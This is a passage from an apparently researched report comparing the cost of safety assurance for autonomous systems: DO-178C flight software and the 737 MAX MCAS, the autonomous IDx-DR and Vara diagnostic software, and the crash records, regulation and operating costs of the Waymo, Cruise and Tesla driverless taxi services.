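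EUROCONTROL's rates are probably the best guide for setting a budget, because a real level A budget has to cover complexity too. COCOMO II comes closer to isolating the effect of criticality, but it models software in general, and its ratings depend on the planners' judgement. None of these estimates includes a measure of autonomy.

### The hours behind one flight-control program

Those multipliers come from a Brazilian company's project to write level A software for a fly-by-wire system, in which computers move an aircraft's control surfaces in response to the pilot's commands. From June 2013 to December 2017, the company spent 270,560 hours on about 170,000 lines of code. That is 1.6 hours a line, or about five lines per person per day, well inside EUROCONTROL's range for level A. At an assumed $100 an hour, the software would have cost $27 million, or $159 a line.

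The total includes design and coding, so it is an upper limit on what the company spent on assuring the software before certification. It excludes maintenance, including the cost of re-assurance after later changes. Staffing gives some idea of how much of the work was verification. The company had 55 people on the project during verification, the largest team of any phase, compared with 45 during coding. Of the 71 objectives for level A, 43 concern verification.

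The planners used COCOMO II to predict that the project would take 1,257 person-months of 152 hours each. It took 1,780. A later analysis reported this as a 40% error and suggested that the model had left out the extra tasks in DO-178C. The formula in that analysis divides the shortfall by the actual effort, which gives an error of 29%. The planners had also expected only 140,000 lines of code, and the program had 170,000. With the actual line count, COCOMO II predicts about 1,560 person-months, which is 12% too low. More than half of the shortfall therefore came from underestimating the program's size, and DO-178C's extra tasks can explain at most the rest.

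The model also shows that other causes of cost could easily be mistaken for an effect of autonomy. For this project the exponent E was 1.11, so a program twice as long would take 2.16 times the effort. If more autonomous systems need longer programs, the added length alone will raise their costs more than proportionally. Team cohesion also affects the estimate. The planners gave the project the lowest rating for it because the team's members were new to one another and some worked for a supplier in another country. At this size, the model predicts that such a team needs 31% more effort than one with the best rating, which is more than half the effect of the whole reliability scale.

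### Which checks practitioners think are worth the money

*Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) reports a survey of American developers, managers and certification specialists about DO-178B. The survey received 300 replies, 292 of them complete, from people at companies whose products ranged from cockpit displays to engine controls. For several required activities, respondents reported what the work cost, what it was worth, and how much of it their company would do if the standard didn't require it. Only people with relevant experience answered the questions on MC/DC and on tool qualification, which means showing that a software tool is reliable enough to use in the work.

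| Activity | Cost is substantial or nearly prohibitive | Extremely or somewhat valuable | Would do as much, or almost as much, without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC/DC | 75% | 48% | 24% |
| Tracing requirements through to code and tests | 55% | 87% | 66% |
| Checks by an independent person | 48% | 82% | 59% |
| Tool qualification | 40% | No figure | Under 37% |
| Quality assurance | 32% | 57–79%, depending on the objective | 73% |

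MC/DC came out worst. Half of the respondents thought it had marginal or no value, and 71% had rarely or never found an error with it. Yet 21 respondents had used it to find safety-critical errors, though some may have been describing the same ones, and Hayhurst and colleagues couldn't tell how many were distinct. An activity that seldom finds errors can still be worth its cost when a single missed error could bring down an aircraft. It may also prevent errors. One respondent thought that knowing the code would be tested for MC/DC had improved its design.

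The survey collected opinions rather than cost records, and it is now 27 years old. Several respondents had already seen the cost of MC/DC fall once they had tools for it. The ranking of activities is therefore more useful today than the percentages.

Respondents also described costs that had little to do with the DAL. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, certifies aircraft through regional offices. Of 52 respondents who had worked with more than one office, 39 had received inconsistent guidance, and 61% of those said it led to major extra costs. More than half of all respondents had made document updates near the end of a project that had no effect on safety or maintenance. Companies with many approved projects attributed a smaller share of their costs to quality assurance. Two companies could therefore spend very different amounts to certify the same software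 at the same DAL.

Even certified software sometimes needed correction in service. About 28% of respondents had worked on a system in which a software-related error led to a service bulletin or an airworthiness directive, the notices used to tell operators to correct a fault. They listed 146 causes: 69 were in the requirements, 35 in the code and 32 in the design. Coverage testing is best at finding mistakes in the code, but a program that meets all its requirements can still be dangerous if those requirements are wrong.

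### How MCAS outgrew its safety rating

Boeing's 737 MAX had a flight-control function of this kind, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In the original design, MCAS acted only in extreme high-speed manoeuvres, needed readings from two kinds of sensor, and could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The new version could act repeatedly and relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

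Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. It kept that rating after giving MCAS more authority. It also didn't send the FAA any certification documents detailing the change, and key FAA engineers didn't know about it. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings made MCAS repeatedly push down the noses of two airliners, and both crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

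MCAS moved the stabiliser as specified, so more coverage testing would only have confirmed that the code was correct. Holloway and Graydon point out that the reasoning behind DO-178C relies on a separate safety assessment to identify the dangers and set the DAL. If that assessment underrates a failure, developers can meet every objective for the wrong DAL. When MCAS gained authority, Boeing needed to repeat the safety assessment thoroughly, including the assumption about how pilots would react. No cost-per-line figure includes this re-assurance cost.

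The MCAS case also shows how autonomy can affect a DAL indirectly. A DAL depends on how severe a failure would be, and engineers judge severity partly by what the crew could do about the failure. If a failure is "major" with an alert pilot ready to correct it but "catastrophic" without one, removing the pilot would move the software from level C to level A. Each line of code would then cost three to five times as much at EUROCONTROL's rates. The increase would be at most 54% under COCOMO II's reliability multiplier, and Hilderman would expect it to be small.

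Under DO-178C, greater autonomy can raise the cost in steps, by making failures more severe and so moving the software to a higher design assurance level (DAL). Level A is the highest, so a fly-by-wire program already at level A would face no further objectives under the standard if it gained more authority, even if that authority created new dangers. None of these aviation figures comes from certifying one function twice at the same DAL, first as advice to the pilot and then as an automatic action.

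### Standards for machine learning

DO-178C works best when engineers can trace each piece of code back to a requirement, and machine learning breaks that link. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) explains that developers infer complex functions, such as seeing in poor visibility or predicting the best flight path, from data instead of coding them from requirements.

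Test coverage is also much weaker evidence for a neural network. A simple network multiplies and adds numbers in the same order whatever its input, so a single test image can run every statement and show almost nothing about whether the network recognises runways. Developers need other evidence, such as checks that the training data represent the whole operating domain. Retraining may also change most of the network's weights at once, which makes it hard to limit re-assurance to the parts that changed. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still finds uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

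EUROCAE and SAE International are writing a standard, ED-324/ARP6983, to fill the gap. According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025*, it will be the first international standard for developing and certifying AI built into aircraft and ground equipment. The joint committee dates from 2019. It released a draft for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The target for publication was then June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but the committee's page now lists the standard as a draft due on December 31, 2026 (EUROCAE, *WG-114*). Developers can't yet reliably estimate the cost of following the standard because they don't have the final text.

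The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has introduced a scale that comes closer to measuring autonomy. It sorts AI systems by their relationship to the people who use them. At level 0, the AI gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. At level 1, it helps a person understand a situation or make a decision. At level 2, it makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight. At level 3, it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

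EASA's rules for these systems are also unfinished. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, but as of September EASA had not published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. The rules for Level 3 are at an earlier stage. EASA added the level to its guidance in June 2026, in a draft concept paper that also covers reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error).

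An AI function could have both a DAL, based on the severity of its failure, and an EASA level, based on the human's role. If developers recorded costs under both, analysts could compare the costs of level 1 and level 2 systems at the same DAL.

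## The same medical task with and without a physician deciding

Medical imaging allows a closer comparison than aviation does, because two programs can differ mainly in whether a physician or the program decides. Both can look for the same disease in the same kind of image, with one marking its findings for a physician and the other giving the result itself. Criticality is similar because a missed case can do the patient the same harm either way, and complexity need not differ much because the same algorithm can do both jobs.

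### The trial behind IDx-DR

IDx-DR checks people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Staff at a primary care practice photograph each eye twice, and within seconds the software reports whether the patient has more than a mild form of the disease. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, and the rest come back for another test later. No physician interprets the photographs. In April 2018 IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in any field of medicine.

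*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study behind that decision. The study was prospective, meaning the researchers fixed the software and the pass marks before collecting the images. From January to July 2017 they enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices. The staff who operated the system had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training.

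The researchers also needed a reference standard, a trusted diagnosis to compare with the software's. A certified photographer took wider, stereoscopic photographs of the same eyes, along with scans of the retina's layers. Three expert readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's results. IDx, the maker, paid for the trial, so an outside company locked the software before the first patient arrived and withheld the results from IDx until the trial ended. A second company managed the data and audited the sites.

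The researchers could fully analyse 819 participants. The software detected 173 of the 198 who had the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease it detects) was 87.2%, against a target of 85%, and its specificity (the share of patients without the disease it clears) was 90.7%, against a target of 82.5%.

The trial included only 198 diseased patients, so its sensitivity estimate is fairly imprecise, with a 95% interval from 81.8% to 91.2%. The formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%. If the FDA had required the same confidence that sensitivity was above 85%, software with a true sensitivity of 87.2% would have needed about 890 diseased patients for an even chance of passing. That would have meant roughly 3,700 participants if the same share had the disease. Diseased patients were already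 hard to find, so partway through the trial the investigators began to seek out people with poorly controlled blood sugar, of whom 32% had the disease, compared with 19% of the other participants.

An almost identical version of the software had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory set of images. At that rate, the trial would have had about a quarter as many misses. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the gap to a stricter reference standard, less skilled photographers and a less selective choice of patients. Because the standard was stricter, some of the gap comes from more accurate grading of the images rather than worse performance by the software.

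Besides the trial, the evidence in the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), included a hazard analysis, cybersecurity controls and a study of whether different operators and cameras gave the same result. The results agreed in 99.6% of 240 sets of images, which came from only 24 people.

### Evidence for software that assists a reader

Most imaging software still leaves the decision to a physician. DeepHealth's chest X-ray software, for example, which the FDA cleared in September 2026, marks suspected abnormalities (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). Under US regulations in the eCFR, the clinical user of software that characterises suspicious lesions makes the diagnosis, and the maker must test whether the software improves that user's performance.

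Makers usually do this with a reader study, in which physicians read archived images with and without the software's help. The study is normally retrospective, so nobody has to recruit patients, train clinic staff or wait for cases of disease. But it takes physicians' time. If 15 radiologists each read 300 images both ways, at two minutes a reading, the readings take 300 hours in total.

The maker of an autonomous product doesn't have to pay for those hours, because there is no reader whose performance needs testing. It has to show instead that the whole process, including the photography and the handling of poor images, works without an expert. In the IDx-DR trial, 33 participants got no diagnosis because the software rejected their images as inadequate, and ten of them had the disease. According to the FDA's summary, such patients must be retested or sent to a specialist. A physician reading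 the images could have made that decision case by case.

### Routes to market and what they cost

A maker can bring a device to the American market by three main routes. The fees below, from FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*, apply from October 2026 to September 2027.

| Route | What the maker must show | Standard fee | Small-business fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | The device is substantially equivalent to one legally on sale | $28,653 | $7,163 |
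| De Novo | A new type of low- or moderate-risk device is safe and effective | $191,020 | $47,755 |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | A high-risk device is safe and effective | $636,732 | $159,183 |

The 510(k) is by far the most common of these. The FDA received 4,151 510(k)s and 69 De Novo requests in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*.

Fees are a small part of the total cost. At an assumed $1,000 per participant, a 900-person trial would cost $900,000, nearly five times the current De Novo fee. *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (Makower, Meer and Denend, 2010), a survey of more than 200 companies, provides the best-known estimates of total cost. Bringing a device from concept to market cost an average of $31 million for a 510(k) device and $94 million for a PMA device. Companies attributed $24 million and $75 million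 of these sums, respectively, to activities required by or related to the FDA. MedCity News reported that industry associations sponsored the survey, and Makower and his colleagues used it to argue that American regulation was too expensive.

*Estimated Cost of Developing a Therapeutic Complex Medical Device in the US* (Sertkaya, DeVries and colleagues, 2022) puts the average development cost at $522 million, including the cost of capital and of failed projects. FDA submission and review made up 0.5% of that, or about $2.6 million. The earlier survey's share is around 80% because it counts everything companies did to satisfy the FDA, while the 0.5% covers only the final stage. Neither percentage measures assurance cost, because the survey's may include work that a careful company would do anyway, and the later one leaves out all the testing before submission.

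These averages also don't isolate the effect of autonomy. In the survey, a PMA device costs three times as much as a 510(k) device, but the FDA assigns the routes largely by risk and novelty. Sertkaya and colleagues studied devices such as pacemakers and left out diagnostic devices. The FDA put IDx-DR in Class II, its middle risk class, along with the assistive software for suspicious lesions, so deciding without a physician didn't push IDx-DR onto the most expensive route.

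### Separating autonomy from novelty

IDx-DR took the De Novo route because no equivalent device existed. Muoio reported in *FDA permits marketing of AI software that autonomously detects diabetic retinopathy* that Viz.AI's software, which highlights possible strokes on brain scans for a clinician to review, had taken the same route a few months earlier. Since only IDx-DR made the decision without a clinician, the De Novo fee reflects novelty rather than autonomy.

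Later products could avoid that fee. BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* explained that future devices of the same type could use the 510(k) route by claiming equivalence to IDx-DR. EyeArt did so in 2020 (Innolitics' *K200667*, 2020, reproduces the clearance letter), and AEYE-DS followed in 2022. At today's rates, each would save $162,367 in fees. They could also work from published requirements, whereas IDx had to settle its trial's design and targets with the FDA.

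But the later makers still ran trials on patients. AEYE-DS had a pivotal study of 531 people, according to Innolitics' *K221183* (2022). *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, by Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), reports three prospective studies of the system with more than 1,200 patients in all. Eyenuk, the maker of EyeArt, already had a retrospective study of an earlier version, described by Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues (2019) in *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*. It used images from 101,710 patient visits, over a hundred times the number of people in the IDx-DR trial. EyeArt's 2020 clearance was nonetheless based on a pivotal trial, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

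Novelty can't explain why trials continued after the first product. The regulations now require all retinal diagnostic software of this type to have clinical tests under the expected conditions of use, a training programme for operators and a test of whether the training works (eCFR). Autonomy is the more likely reason for much of this, since no expert reviews the software's result before it reaches the patient. But some of it comes from the operating domain, because IDx-DR moved screening out of eye clinics and gave the camera to beginners. Even if those beginners had sent their photographs to a distant ophthalmologist, someone would still have needed to check that the photographs were good enough.

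Changes to an autonomous product can also require new trials. The FDA authorised IDx-DR for one camera model, and IDx had to write a protocol defining which software changes would need a new 510(k). The company, by then called Digital Diagnostics, ran another prospective study at eight primary care practices in 2023 when it paired an improved system with a cheaper handheld camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the study. The new camera took one image per eye instead of two and covered less of the retina, so the old trial's results couldn't show how well the new system worked.

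IDx-DR still needed much less extra evidence than one might calculate from the removal of a human check, because the FDA didn't require it to match the combined performance of software and an ophthalmologist. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended, so for many patients the realistic alternative to IDx-DR was no examination. In three studies cited by Abràmoff and colleagues, ophthalmologists detected only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. A specialist still examines everyone who tests positive, so only negative results go without an expert's check.

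### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained European certification for software that can report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist. Vara (2026) describes it as the first breast AI certified anywhere to do this. European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, although about 97% are normal. The software reports the examinations it classifies as clearly normal, which saves two readings per examination, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others.

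The two versions of Vara's software differ in fewer ways than the systems in the IDx-DR comparison. The earlier version, sold since 2019 as an aid to radiologists, was for the same disease and the same kind of image as the autonomous one. It was already in Class IIb, the second-highest European risk class, according to the University of Lübeck, and the autonomous version is in the same class.

The main clinical evidence came from PRAIM, a prospective study of 461,818 women in Germany. But Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, points out that PRAIM tested a different mode of use, in which the software supported radiologists who still made the decisions. Because radiologists read the images the software called normal, such a study can show how many cancers the software would have missed, but not how a screening programme performs once radiologists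 stop reading those images.

Vara attributes the certification largely to ATMON, a monitoring system that runs after release. ATMON sets how cautious the software is at each site and tracks changes in mammography equipment, daily performance, the cancer detection rate and the share of women recalled for further tests. If these measures go outside set limits, radiologists at the site go back to reading every mammogram. The programme must therefore keep enough radiologists available at short notice, which costs money even if they are seldom needed.

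The software also becomes harder to monitor when radiologists stop reading every image. Radiologists who read them all can find some of the cancers it misses within days, but a cancer in an unread mammogram may be found only when the woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening. A programme could have radiologists read a random sample of the cleared images, but this would use up some of the savings.

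Autonomy doesn't account for all of the monitoring cost, however. Vara has tracked every clinical case since 2019, when its software only assisted radiologists, and now offers ATMON to customers who keep their radiologists. Seven years of assistive use also supplied evidence for the autonomous version while the product was already on the market, which a company starting with an autonomous product would not have. Vara doesn't expect screening programmes to adopt the autonomous mode immediately, so there is no record yet of what it costs to monitor that mode in routine use.

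In 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to two products that take over a more limited part of the work, drafting radiology reports. The status brings closer contact with FDA reviewers but no permission to sell. The products are from Aidoc (Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026)) and Harrison.ai (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026)).

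### What a cleaner comparison would need

Liability complicates any comparison of total costs. The makers of autonomous retinal software accept liability by contract in place of the clinician, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. Compensation and insurance cover harm rather than build confidence in the software, so they aren't assurance costs. But a company that expects to pay for missed cases has a reason to test more than the regulator requires, and its accounts might not separate the cost of that extra testing from the cost of the required testing.

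A cleaner study would use one locked algorithm, one camera and the same clinic staff and patients. The software would assess each patient alone, and a physician would then decide with its help. Researchers would compare both decisions with the same reference standard and calculate the cost of showing that each arrangement missed no more than, say, five cases per 1,000 patients. Neither version should be the first of its kind, and the researchers should report liability costs separately and include several years of monitoring and updates.

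Vara has already had one product certified in both roles. Its spending on each certification would be the closest available substitute for such a study, although the software, the company's experience and European law all changed between 2019 and 2026.

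## What driverless fleets have had to show and spend

Driverless taxis, like the mammogram software, usually start under human supervision and lose it later. Three American companies have publicly tried to remove the supervisor. Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, runs thousands of taxis with nobody at the wheel. Cruise did the same on a smaller scale until a crash in 2023, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding it. Tesla sells driver assistance to ordinary motorists and now also runs some taxis with no supervisor in the car.

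### What the rules require

How much more a maker must show as the car takes over the driver's jobs depends on where it sells the car.

| Rules | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Conditional automation (Level 3) | Driverless service (Level 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Maker certifies that the car meets ordinary safety standards and reports serious crashes | The same, with wider crash reporting | As for Level 3, plus an exemption if the car lacks standard controls |
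| California | No special permit | Permits for testing and deployment | Permits for testing with and without a driver, for deployment and for carrying passengers |
| UN framework | Approval that covers how the car keeps the driver attentive | Approval that covers the handover, normally with at least ten seconds' warning | Under a general regulation drafted for adoption in 2026: a safety case, an audit of the maker, tests and monitoring in service |
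| United Kingdom | Ordinary vehicle approval | Authorisation, with a person in the car ready to take over | Authorisation, plus a licensed operator |

US federal rules change the least as cars gain autonomy. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve cars before sale, and its standards include no test of how well a car drives itself. A taxi without a steering wheel needs an exemption because the standards assume a human driver. In July 2026 NHTSA gave the robotaxi company Zoox an exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026).

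The UN framework, which Europe and Japan follow, requires more evidence before sale. The main document for a driverless system is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the goal is for these cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That standard is higher than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so the cost of complying is still unknown.

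None of these regimes requires a company to prove a low death rate by test driving before release, which RAND calculated would take 275 million miles.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes. The intervals come from a standard calculation for rare events that treats the human rate as exact.

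| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Crash with an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo includes crashes regardless of fault. The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage records for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers give more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most. They also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, since a collision between two human-driven cars involves two drivers. Nationally there are 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing a driverless fleet's crashed vehicles with human crashes would make the fleet look much worse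 than it is.

The researchers make one adjustment that favours Waymo, raising the human injury crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. They do not make this correction for crashes involving airbag deployments or serious injuries.

The benchmark also includes old cars and impaired drivers. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles addressed the problem of old cars by also comparing the taxis with recent models. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts that the study found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo than for all drivers and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars. The newer cars' safety features therefore explain little of the gap.

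In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, found a smaller difference using a different measure, crashes serious enough to report to the police. Waymo had 64 over about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles, which found a 55% reduction in police-reported crashes. Waymo's advantage seems to be larger for crashes that hurt people than for crashes in general.

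The reduction also depends on the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. It had 88 in front-to-rear collisions, where human drivers would have had 169, a reduction of only 48%. Airbags deployed in 9 head-on collisions, compared with 13 for human drivers, but that difference could be due to chance.

Waymo hasn't driven far enough to detect a significant difference in deaths between its taxis and human drivers, so it doesn't report deaths separately. American drivers have had between 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, they would have three or four deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. Even a record with no deaths would be borderline evidence that Waymo's rate is lower, and one death in any crash involving a Waymo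 taxi would leave it unclear. Waymo's comparisons also leave out freeways, where it has driven few miles, and none of its five areas gets much snow.

### Evidence that came after release

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, when it had almost none of this evidence. Its first million driverless miles included two collisions of the kind people would normally report to the police (Waymo, 2023). By today's benchmark, human drivers have a serious crash about once in 4.8 million miles, so driving the first million without one would have been almost no evidence about serious injuries. A fleet needs to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it has fewer of them than human drivers. By October 2023, when Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared injury rates, Waymo had driven half that distance.

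Waymo based its decision to release the cars on other evidence. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its system in place of each driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo also compares its collision avoidance with a model of an attentive, sober driver. It checks each new software version against acceptance criteria and sets out the whole argument in a safety case. Waymo says its crash statistics establish only whether its process for deciding if the cars are safe enough has worked, not whether they are safe enough.

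Operating the cars before proving their serious-injury rate made the evidence far cheaper, since passengers paid for some of the miles. A maker that had to prove the rate in advance would have had to pay safety drivers for those 14 million miles. But operating first exposed other road users to the cars before anyone could measure how often the cars caused serious injuries.

### What the companies have spent

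Alphabet doesn't publish separate accounts for Waymo, which is part of its Other Bets division. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that Other Bets lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, so the division's operating costs were about $2.42 billion. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October.

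Waymo's reported total was just over 220 million miles at the end of March (CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026)), so it drove about 51 million in the next three months. If it drove as far in the third quarter, the division's $2.42 billion in costs comes to about $47 a mile. That is a rough ceiling on what Waymo spends per mile, because the division also includes unrelated businesses. Waymo's share pays for vehicles, depots, engineers and expansion as well as assurance.

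Safety drivers are easier to price. Assuming a driver costs $40 an hour, including overheads, and a car averages 15 miles per hour, one driver per car costs $2.67 a mile. Driverless cars replace these drivers with a smaller remote staff, who help when a car meets something confusing, such as an unusual road closure. Seven companies described these staff to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says the company's driverless trucks must stay safe even if nobody answers a request for help. Waymo's reply describes a similar arrangement, in which the car can reject a remote worker's advice and handles emergencies itself.

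About 70 Waymo agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which together drive more than 4 million miles a week (Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026)). That is one agent for every 43 vehicles. At the same assumed $40 an hour,

staffing cost per vehicle-hour = $40 × 70 / 3,000 = $0.93.

This spreads the cost over every hour of the week, including hours when a car is parked. At an average of 15 miles per hour, the fleet would drive about 267,000 hours a week, so the cost would be $1.76 per driving hour, or 12 cents a mile. Half of the agents work in the Philippines, where wages are lower, so the real figure is probably smaller.

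Cruise needed more people, with 1.5 workers for each car, according to a New York Times investigation cited in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026). Covering one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, so if the 1.5 were employees rather than people on shift, Cruise had about 0.36 workers on duty per car, at a cost of $14 an hour. The 1.5 may have included field crews, whom Waymo leaves out of its 70. A cost model described by Salvador found that robotaxis would cut frontline taxi jobs by 57% to 76%, so 24% to 43% of those jobs would remain even without drivers.

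Testing in simulation costs more when crashes are rarer. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated episodes, which took 936 hours on several rented 36-core machines. Assuming ten machines at $1.50 an hour each, this would have cost about $14,000. Autoware crashed about 2,000 times as often as a human driver, so collecting as many crashes from a system as safe as a person would take 2,000 times as much simulated driving and cost about $28 million by the same method.

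Hardly any of this spending is labelled as assurance. Waymo's agents answer questions about road closures, but they also check whether a car is clean. Even if all their time counted as assurance, it would make up only 12 cents of a possible $47 a mile. Waymo also tests its remote-assistance system in every software release, recertifies agents every six months and had an outside company, TÜV SÜD, audit the programme in 2025. These are clearly assurance costs, but Waymo did not state the amounts in its reply.

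### How Cruise lost its permits

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her too and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A person at the wheel would probably have known that she was under the car.

Cruise's first report to NHTSA omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian. On October 24, 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, recalled the software in 950 cars and laid off about a quarter of its staff. California's utilities regulator fined Cruise $112,500, NHTSA fined it $1.5 million, and Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine for filing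 a false report.

These penalties add up to about $2.1 million. General Motors had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the taxi business. It expected this to save over $1 billion a year. At that rate, running Cruise for the 14 months after the suspension cost more than 500 times as much as the penalties. The crash doesn't explain the whole loss, since General Motors also cited growing competition and the expense of building a fleet. But Cruise couldn't operate without regulators' confidence, and a software fix didn't restore it.

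Outsiders couldn't easily judge whether Cruise's cars were unusually dangerous. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving them but couldn't calculate a crash rate because it had mileage only for Waymo. Publishing mileage is a form of assurance that costs a company less than losing a permit.

### Tesla's supervised and unsupervised cars

Tesla gathers most of its evidence from customers. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software steers and controls speed while the owner watches the road and takes over when necessary. Waymo paid its safety drivers, but Tesla's customers supervise the car unpaid, so Tesla can collect driving data at very low cost. The data show how well the person and the software drive together, not how well the software drives alone.

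The count of unsupervised miles therefore started near zero. In July 2026 Tesla cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). By the rule of three, 380,000 miles without an injury crash would rule out a rate above 7.9 per million miles, more than twice the 3.25 in Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin. In August Tesla's Austin cars appeared to be running without monitors inside (Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*), and on September 3 Tesla announced that it had passed a million unsupervised miles (James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). A million miles without an injury crash would be just enough to show a rate below that of Austin's human drivers. It would be too few to show the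 same for serious injuries, since human drivers there have one serious crash in about 6 million miles.

In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a pseudonymous critic of Tesla calculates from federal crash reports that crashes in both services have grown faster than miles driven. For supervised cars, non-highway crashes with airbags deployed rose 186% in a year, to 414 between January and September. City driving grew from 36% to 42% of the miles, so some of the increase comes from harder roads rather than worse software.

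Tesla's remote staff have more authority than Waymo's. According to Tesla's reply to Senator Markey, they may steer a car directly at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. Waymo has a tool that lets staff prompt a stranded car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had never used it outside training. A company that lets people drive remotely has to assure a second system that includes the video link and the remote driver. Markey's office argues that safeguards for remote staff should be stricter when nobody in the car can take over.

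### Fleet size, new cities and new software

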